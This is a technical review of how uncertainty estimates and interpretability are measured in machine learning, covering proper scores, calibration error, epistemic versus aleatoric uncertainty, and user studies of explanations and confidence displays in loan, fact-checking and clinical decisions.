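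The Brier score is strictly proper. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is usually the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If an applicant's true probability of default is p and the bank reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The bank can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

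*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) splits the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + miscalibration

To find sharpness and miscalibration, the bank groups applicants by the default probability the model gave them. Sharpness is how much the default rate varies between the groups. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's predicted probability and its default rate. Because the score combines the two, a model can score well by separating cases sharply even if its probabilities are off. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) therefore considers proper scores of limited use for measuring calibration directly.

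The same paper cites Merkle and Steyvers's finding that different scoring rules can rank the same models differently. Suppose ten borrowers all repaid. Model A had given each of them a 0.65 probability of repaying, while Model B had given nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001. Lower is better for both scores used here. Model B has the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.123), but Model A has the better logarithmic score (0.62 bits against 1.01). The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

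### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error measures only how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It groups predictions by their stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose the bank's model makes 200 predictions. Of 100 at a confidence of 0.9, 80 are right, and of 100 at 0.6, 60 are right. The error is

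(100/200) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (100/200) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

Of the 200 predictions, 140 are right, or 70 per cent, so a programmer could get a calibration error of zero by replacing every confidence with the base rate, 0.7. The table compares this with the original model and with a version that changes 0.9 to 0.8. The Brier scores compare each confidence with whether the prediction is right. The last column shows the accuracy on the remaining predictions if the bank passes the less confident half to a human colleague.

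| Confidences | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy on the half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.200 | 80% |
| Always 0.7 (base rate) | 0 | 0.210 | 70% |

The base-rate version is perfectly calibrated but gives the bank no way to rank its cases, so the half it passes on is no more doubtful than the half it keeps. This version does better than the original model on calibration error but not on the Brier score. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes this point about rain forecasts and adds that calibration is harder to achieve for more informative predictions.

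In a finite sample, calibration error can be lower for someone who always predicts the base rate than for someone who reports the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which people's true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Always predicting 0.5 gives an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whereas reporting each person's true probability gives an error of at least 1/3. This is because the true probabilities are all different, so each person forms a group of one, whose observed frequency is either 0 or 1.

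Hartline, Hu and Wu propose a measure without this flaw. For each possible boundary between 0 and 1, it adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes on each side and squares the two sums. It then averages the result over all boundaries. No predictions have a lower expected error on this measure than the true probabilities. In a large sample, though, the base-rate predictor still scores close to zero, as any calibrated predictor must.

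When each prediction has a different confidence, the usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins, such as 0.85 to 0.95. Errors within a bin can then cancel. If half the predictions in that bin have a confidence of 0.86 and are right 95 per cent of the time, and the other half have 0.94 and are right 85 per cent of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates can miss some kinds of miscalibration and are very sensitive to the number of bins.

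An overall calibration figure can also hide poor calibration on one class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that detect clinical conditions and found much larger calibration errors for patients who had a condition than for those who didn't, regardless of the number of bins. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends reporting accuracy and calibration error alongside a proper score, so that readers can see whether better calibration came with a loss of sharpness.

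### Coverage and width

For ranges, such as the bank's flat valuations, coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value) corresponds to calibration, and width corresponds to sharpness. The bank could achieve exactly 90 per cent coverage with useless ranges by giving nine flats in ten a range from zero to a trillion and the tenth a range that is certainly wrong. In astrophysics, *On the Energy Distribution of the Galactic Center Excess' Sources* (2025) shows that error bars of random width can also be calibrated without being useful.

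Width alone is just as easy to fake, since a range can be a single point. A proper score for 90 per cent ranges combines width and coverage by taking the width and adding 20 times the distance by which the range misses the true value. For a range from 265,000 to 335,000, the score is 70,000 if the flat sells for 300,000 and 270,000 if it sells for 345,000. Like coverage, this score doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

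### Error against rejection

An error-versus-rejection curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it abstains on more of its most uncertain cases. In the calibration example, the error rate starts at 30 per cent and falls to 20 per cent once the model abstains on half the cases. With the base-rate version, the error rate stays at 30 per cent.

The curve depends on how the model's confidences rank its cases, not on their size, so it can't reveal that they are all higher than they should be. It also combines the quality of that ranking with the model's overall accuracy. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of photographs. On ImageNet, two methods that train a network to output second-order predictions directly were considerably better than the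 rest at assigning more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. They lost this advantage when methods were scored by accuracy after abstaining, because they classified fewer images correctly to begin with.

Ranking the estimators by calibration gave yet another order. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's final scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, was no better than an ordinary network at ranking errors but had a much lower calibration error. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that no single estimator suits every task.

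### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also mix familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and check whether the model is more uncertain about the unfamiliar ones. The usual score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model with a high AUROC can still have low uncertainty about some unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a network trained on handwritten digits that has very low uncertainty about some pictures of clothing.

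The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher picks. Mucsányi and colleagues used corrupted photographs. The method that did best at one level of corruption measured distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. They had tuned it on that same level, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether the models' epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, so distance alone separates them. Wizgall and colleagues then repeated the test on red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. These red wines differed only in their unusual combinations of measurements.

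| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Latent Gaussian process (VLGP) | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Linear regression is the most transparent method in the table. Its epistemic estimate is essentially the leverage the bank used for its flats. Leverage measures distance, so the estimate does no better than guessing when the distances match, even though the trained classifier shows that the two kinds of wine still differ. A bank that tested its model only on incomes far above the usual range would learn little about how the model handles unusual combinations of ordinary incomes and debts.

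### No observed truth for epistemic uncertainty

None of these measures scores epistemic uncertainty directly, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose a forecaster believes in a spread of default probabilities with mean m, and will pay a loss L(R, outcome) for reporting the spread R. Before the outcome is known, the expected loss is

m × L(R, default) + (1 − m) × L(R, repaid)

The forecaster's actual spread affects the expected loss only through its mean, which is 1/2 for both the owner of the fair coin and the owner of the trick coin. So no loss function can make honesty the only best policy for both owners. Bengs and colleagues extend their earlier finding about particular loss functions to loss functions in general. They also point out that there is no true second-order distribution to compare a prediction with.

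Repeated outcomes would help. If the trick-coin maker's biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two tosses of the same coin will both land heads a third of the time, compared with a quarter for fair coins. Someone with many of the maker's coins could check this by tossing each one twice, but a bank doesn't see repeated outcomes for the same loan applicant.

Researchers therefore rely on substitute tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs or abstaining. Jiménez and colleagues object that these tasks mix several sources of uncertainty and that a method may do well on them for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. Abstaining, for example, benefits from total uncertainty. They recommend simulation instead. They trained networks from 10 random starting points on each of 20 artificial data sets and found how much variation an ordinary ensemble misses.

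Wizgall and colleagues went further and built data with a known answer. They kept the features of 13 real tables but generated the outcomes themselves, from a known distribution over functions and a known amount of noise. From these they could calculate which functions remained plausible after a model had seen its training data. They define a model's true epistemic uncertainty as its expected extra error across those functions. For squared error, this is

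variance of the plausible answers + (model's prediction − mean of the plausible answers)²

Suppose the plausible values of a flat have a mean of 300,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and the model predicts 330,000. The epistemic uncertainty is 20,000² + 30,000², which corresponds to a typical error of about 36,000. Reporting only the standard deviation of 20,000 leaves out the 30,000 difference between the prediction and the mean.

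They tested 17 methods. The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty (1 means the same order) ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the first term of the formula more closely than the sum, which is consistent with Jiménez and colleagues' complaint that the usual estimates omit bias. The true uncertainty in these tests depends on the distribution over functions that the researchers chose, but the ranking of methods was broadly stable across the three kinds they tried.

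### Criticisms of the entropy split

The entropy split is the most common way to separate the two parts, but *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a sensible measure should have and shows that the split violates several of them.

One requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. The owner of the untested trick coin is in that position, yet the split assigns 0.72 bits to chance and only 0.28 to ignorance. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit for someone who knows far more, namely that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the epistemic part measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

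Another property is that shifting all the predictions by the same amount should leave the epistemic part unchanged. If two ensemble members predict default probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the epistemic part is 0.029 bits. If they predict 0.8 and 1.0, the gap between them is the same but the epistemic part is 0.108 bits.

These numbers are defensible, because the epistemic part measures how much one outcome reveals about which hypothesis is right. A single toss shows whether a coin has two heads or two tails, but reveals little about a bias that could take any value. Likewise, one repayment would rule out a model that gave default a probability of 1.0. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and dispute only the name. They mention that earlier researchers had proposed the quantity for choosing which examples to label next, a choice that depends on how much each label would reveal.

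Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A learner with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both are on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the outcome really is random. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true randomness.

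Their experiments showed related problems. They trained image classifiers and other models on growing shares of the data, from 1 to 100 per cent. The aleatoric estimates should have risen towards a constant, but in three of four cases they started high and fell, so some epistemic uncertainty had been counted as aleatoric. When photographs were shrunk to three pixels by three, accuracy collapsed, but an ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low. Two methods also split the same uncertainty differently. After training on rectangles, both were more uncertain about irregular polygons, but the ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, while a Bayesian approximation showed a rise almost only in the epistemic estimate.

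### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty measure different things, some cases should be high on one and low on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this with twelve methods that produce second-order predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

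Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, treating disagreement between people who labelled the same image as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They also found a lower correlation with separate estimators, getting only 0.15 when they paired the distance-based method with an ordinary network's entropy.

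Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between them for one of its models. Wizgall and colleagues found the problem less severe. In their data, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible answers had an average correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, while those from a method based on boosted trees had a correlation of 1.00, meaning they ranked every case in the same order. When Wizgall and colleagues counted the model's mistakes as epistemic, most methods' estimates were again more correlated than the true values. They tested tabular data with numerical outcomes, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues classified photographs, so both findings may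 be right.

Some designers now train the epistemic and aleatoric estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own parameters and training target, and reports much lower correlations between the two on five benchmarks with no loss of predictive performance. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies a similar idea to a partly transparent model that first predicts concepts people can name and then bases its answer on them. In that model, epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for both and correlated with disagreement among human annotators.

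A low correlation is necessary but not sufficient, since two columns of random numbers would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

### Three levels of evaluation for interpretability

Interpretability can't be checked against an outcome the way a predicted probability can be checked against whether a loan was repaid. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

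| Level | Who takes part | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work | Whether loan officers find more of the model's mistakes |
| Human-grounded | Any people, on a simplified task | Whether people can predict the model's decisions |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many leaves the tree has |

Application-grounded tests give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these tests to compare machine explanations with ones written by people, because a machine's explanation may help and still be worse than a colleague's.

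The most relevant human-grounded test here is forward simulation, in which people see an input and either the model or an explanation of it, then predict the model's output. In a related test, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Forward simulation has its own base-rate problem. If the bank approves 85 per cent of applicants, someone who has never seen the rules can score 85 per cent by always answering "approve", so a score of 90 per cent shows little understanding. The test also does not measure whether the model's output is true, so people could score perfectly on a model that is always wrong.

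Functionally grounded tests use a formal property, most often sparsity, as a proxy. They take little time or money, but Doshi-Velez and Kim accept them mainly when earlier tests on people have shown that the property helps. They also ask how to compare a model sparse in features with one sparse in prototypes. A tree with five leaves and an image classifier with five prototypes are equally sparse by count, but one of the prototypes may be a patch of feathers that nobody can identify.

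"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" suggests a large table for finding out which proxies for interpretability work. Its rows would be real tasks, its columns would be methods, and its cells would record people's performance. Patterns in the table could reveal which properties matter for which tasks. The table would be expensive to fill because each cell would require an experiment with real users.

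### Removing inputs to test an explanation

Researchers also measure the faithfulness of post hoc explanations by removing inputs. In a deletion test, they blank out an image's pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and record the model's score for its original answer. If the score falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as each quarter of the image is removed, the area under the curve is 0.30. If blanking out pixels in random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.55. The smaller area suggests that the model relies on the pixels that the explanation ranks highest.

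The score may fall just because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the model on images with the same pixels missing avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

Deletion tests can also give the wrong result when an output has two sufficient causes, as with the applicant who has both high debts and a missed payment. Removing the debts doesn't change the refusal, so the test would rate debt as unimportant even though it is the reason for refusal under the bank's rules. The test is unnecessary for a transparent model, because readers can see what the model computes.

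### Calibrating a model and explaining it again

One early experiment connects the two sets of measures. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) calibrated five trained image classifiers, using temperature scaling and the more flexible Dirichlet calibration, and compared explanations from before and after.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling | After Dirichlet calibration |
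|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, food | 45% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 64% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50, food | 82% | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNetB0, birds | 80% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Four explanation methods mapped the pixels that mattered most in 2,500 images from each collection. The maps from all four changed noticeably after calibration, and changed most for the two methods that only feed altered images to the network and record its scores. One of these, Meaningful Perturbation, looks for the smallest change to an image that lowers the score most. Its maps became more faithful in deletion tests, less speckled and more stable under small changes to the image. When Scafarto and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on two of the networks, the deletion area was smallest at about the temperature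 that calibrated the network. Calibration made little difference to the faithfulness of maps from the two methods that use the network's gradients.

The overall picture is probably less favourable than these results suggest. Scafarto and colleagues left out three other methods, including the popular Grad-CAM, because early trials showed that calibration hardly affected them. They also acknowledge that deletion tests seem to favour maps that highlight whole regions over maps that highlight fine detail.

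They suggest that a model's interpretability may itself depend on its calibration. This is hard to believe because temperature scaling changes a network's probabilities without changing the chosen class or any earlier step in the network. For example, if the final scores for two classes are 4 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.98, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.88. Meaningful Perturbation, however, adds the network's probability to a fixed penalty on the size of its change to the input, so rescaling the probability alters the balance between them. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can improve some post hoc explanations. It leaves open whether calibration makes any model easier to follow, though it surely doesn't for a decision tree, since changing the percentages in the leaves doesn't alter the questions that lead to them.

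### One score for both

Temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.04 without changing how readable its workings were. An engineer can also change readability without changing the uncertainty estimates, by converting the bank's five-leaf tree into a neural network that gives the same output for every applicant. The two models have identical Brier scores, calibration errors and rejection curves, but a loan officer can follow only the tree. Scores computed only from outputs and outcomes therefore cannot measure interpretability. Sparsity and forward simulation cannot measure the quality of uncertainty estimates, because neither uses outcomes.

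A single score would have to combine both kinds of measurement. Rudin and colleagues' training objective adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, so it already does this if the loss is a proper score, such as the Brier score. With a penalty of 0.001 per leaf, a tree with a Brier score of 0.150 and 5 leaves scores 0.155, and so does a tree with a Brier score of 0.125 and 30 leaves. The total is useful for choosing a model once the bank has set the penalty, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model has few leaves or a low Brier score.

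A test with people might come closer to serving both. Researchers could show people a model and a set of cases, ask how likely each prediction is to be right, and apply the Brier score to their answers. People should score well with a readable model that has accurate training counts, or with one whose flaws are obvious. But they could score equally well by copying the calibrated confidence of a network they don't understand, or by knowing a lot about borrowers. The test measures how well people can judge a model's reliability. Both properties can improve that judgment, and the test can't show which of them did.

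### An experiment at equal accuracy

Sokol and colleagues claim that interpretability is necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty quantification. This is easier to test than the claim that the two are the same idea. The test requires models that differ in transparency but not in accuracy, since inaccuracy alone may make a model's uncertainty estimates poor. Wizgall and colleagues' data would suit this test because the true uncertainty is known.

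1. On each data set, researchers train short trees, sparse linear models, large ensembles of trees and neural networks. They keep only models whose average errors on new cases are within, say, 2 per cent of each other. Artificially weakening the better models would disturb their uncertainty estimates, so data sets without natural ties have to be left out.
2. They measure transparency by forward simulation, compared with guessing the most common output, instead of assuming that small models are readable.
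3. They estimate every model's uncertainty in the same way, by retraining it on resampled data, since linear models have no random starting point to vary.
4. They compare the estimates with the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and also record a proper score, coverage, width and the rejection curve. For unfamiliar inputs, they test both distant cases and odd combinations.

If transparency is necessary, readable models should be consistently better at equal accuracy, and no opaque model should match the best of them. Wizgall and colleagues' results are evidence against this. Of the 17 methods they compared, the two whose estimates agreed best with the truth were a latent Gaussian process and a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, and few people could follow either. Bayesian linear regression, which is easier to follow, agreed less well. However, the methods weren't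 compared at equal accuracy, and most of the true functions were too complicated for a straight line to fit.

Even a clear advantage for short trees could come either from their readability or from their being a narrower model class. The tree converted into a neural network helps to separate these explanations. It would be harder to read but have exactly the same uncertainty scores as the original, so any advantage must come from the restriction on the model's form, not from its readability.

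Readability could still matter if people act on what they read. For example, an expert who sees that a tree treats a flat of 370 square metres like one of 100 could make the model abstain on very large flats. The researchers could test this by giving one group of experts the trees and another group equally accurate networks with post hoc explanations, allowing both the same time to make corrections, and then measuring the uncertainty estimates again. If the trees' estimates improved more than the networks', readability would have helped uncertainty quantification by helping the experts correct the models.

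## What people gain from explanations and from confidence scores

Researchers have tested explanations and confidence scores in experiments where people make a series of decisions with a model's help. Some participants see an explanation, some see a confidence score and some see only the prediction. The researchers usually want to find displays that stop people from following a model's mistakes. The results also bear on whether explanations and uncertainty estimates convey the same thing, because if they did, one might expect them to affect people in the same way.

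### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring this with two rates. The first is how often people whose initial answer is wrong switch to the model's correct answer. The second is how often people whose initial answer is correct keep it when the model's answer is wrong.

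People who are good at rejecting a model's wrong advice can be bad at accepting its correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (86 per cent) but switched to correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 (10 per cent), so they relied on the model too little. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people a meal-planning task about diabetes. Their figures imply that participants switched to correct advice 42 per cent of the time and kept their own correct answer only 54 per cent of the time, so they often followed the model when it was wrong.

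Studies often mix up three outcomes. Trust is what people report feeling about a model, reliance is what they do with its advice, and joint accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. Suppose a loan officer and the bank's model disagree about 100 applicants, and the model is right about 60 of them.

| What the officer sees | Follows the model when it is right | Follows the model when it is wrong | Reliance | Right final decisions |
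|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 55 |
| Prediction and a useful confidence score | 40 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 50% | 70 |

The persuasive explanation raises joint accuracy because it makes the officer follow the model more often, and the model is right more often than the officer. It doesn't help the officer tell good advice from bad. The confidence score improves accuracy much more without changing how often the officer follows the model.

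Trust can also change without a matching change in reliance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners welcomed explanations, and several said that these made them more willing to act on the advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted.

### Predicting strangers' incomes

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment that directly compared explanations and confidence scores. The 72 participants, recruited online, predicted from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. In each case, they made a prediction, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents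 for a right answer and lost 2 for a wrong one.

Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. They chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, but not when it was lower. Participants who did not see the score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the reported figures imply a partial eta squared of about 0.20, which is roughly the share of the variation that the effect explains after setting aside the other effects.

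Joint accuracy did not improve. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, so relying on their own judgement didn't help. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values, which showed how much each fact pushed the prediction up or down. People who saw the chart relied on the model no differently from people who saw only its predictions (p = 0.66), and their accuracy did not improve either. This is weak evidence, because only nine people saw the chart. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment.

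Zhang and colleagues deliberately designed a task on which people and the model performed fairly similarly. In an earlier study by Lai and Tan, the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent, and explanations did improve joint accuracy. But participants also became more willing to accept the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

### Loan applications and fact-checking

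Larger experiments have since confirmed that people respond to how high a confidence score is. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people in six groups judge loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar past applicants, Shapley values, a rule or counterfactuals.

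The odds that people agreed with the model were about 3.4 times higher when its confidence was high than when it was low. Someone who agreed half the time at low confidence would agree about 77 per cent of the time at high confidence. No type of explanation improved accuracy at the planned significance threshold of 0.01, although counterfactuals came close (p = 0.015). In a later, unplanned analysis, counterfactuals increased people's reliance on the model when it was right, even though people found them harder to understand than Shapley values.

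Relying more on confident predictions was not appropriate in this experiment, because the model was less accurate on them. Cau and Spano had chosen eight applications as test cases, and the model was right on two of the four high-confidence ones and three of the four low-confidence ones. A confidence score can change people's behaviour as intended and still mislead them if it isn't calibrated on the cases they see.

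In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a fact-checking language model. Each of 208 people saw eight claims, for example that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it, along with the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents that the model had used, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

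People used 62.6 per cent of the model's high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of its low-certainty ones (partial eta squared 0.21). Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164). The rate was 57.8 per cent with an explanation of the verdict, 51.8 per cent with an explanation of the uncertainty and 54.2 per cent with neither. Trust did not differ between the groups, although both groups given explanations rated what they had read as more helpful than the third group did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that people's confidence in their own decisions also depended on the model's certainty and not on the type of explanation.

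The documents may have hidden an effect of the explanations. Of the people without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups, so they may have learned from the documents what the others learned from the explanations. Because everyone saw the percentage, the experiment shows that its level matters, but not whether people would have done worse without it.

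### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Language models can explain any answer fluently, including a wrong one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied stated confidence and explanation independently in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their main experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. The answers began with wording such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none.

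More confident wording and longer explanations each raised people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. But the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing gives 0.5.

Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were still no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, but keeping its answer would have made them right 39 per cent of the time. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but people's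 lack of knowledge would remain an obstacle with better ones.

Other experiments have also found that explanations can increase confidence or reliance without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the model's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, but they became more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance and that, in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong.

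In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates a language model's answers to exam problems that were too hard for most of them. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements |
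|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. The figures support this only in part, since arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 5-point rise could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides had the most promising result, as it was the only display in the table that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. No group saw a confidence score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a score would have done as well.

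Confidence scores can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini model. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, and focused on 280 sentences on which a fact-checking model had low confidence. On these sentences, the fact-checking model was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while people without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time.

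People who saw the model's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided people when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. Seeing the verdict with a confidence score also made people do worse when the verdict was wrong (p = 0.042), even though the score was low and fairly well calibrated. The verdict alone had no significant effect of this kind. Overall accuracy improved, to 73.3 per cent, only when people saw the model's search results and quotations from web pages without a verdict or confidence score.

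Some explanations do improve reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), giving sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Cited evidence and sources give people something to check, as the quotations did in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

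### Doctors

Doctors should be better placed to overrule a model, because they have knowledge that the model lacks. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that in 24 of 33 assessments, explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and didn't change in 4. These results are more encouraging than those with the general public, but some of the improvement may come from the model's predictions rather than the explanations. In one of the review's examples, accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations, but this comparison doesn't show how much the explanations added.

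Studies can isolate the effect of explanations by adding them in a separate step. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy on their own, then with a model's prediction, then with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation did not significantly change their trust in the model or reliance on it, although their confidence in their own estimates rose.

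In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) varied the explanations and confidence information given to 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. The clinicians judged ten images without help, then ten with the model's diagnosis. The next three sets of ten added, in turn, probabilities, a marking of the suspected tumour, and markings of areas of high and low confidence.

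Showing clinicians a probability below 90 per cent with the diagnosis lowered their trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, compared with showing the diagnosis alone. Higher probabilities had no significant effect on either, although the paper's abstract states that they substantially increased trust. Marking the tumour raised the clinicians' stress. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the changes. The results for diagnostic accuracy are hard to use because the published figures imply a margin of error about 30 times as large for low confidence as for high confidence.

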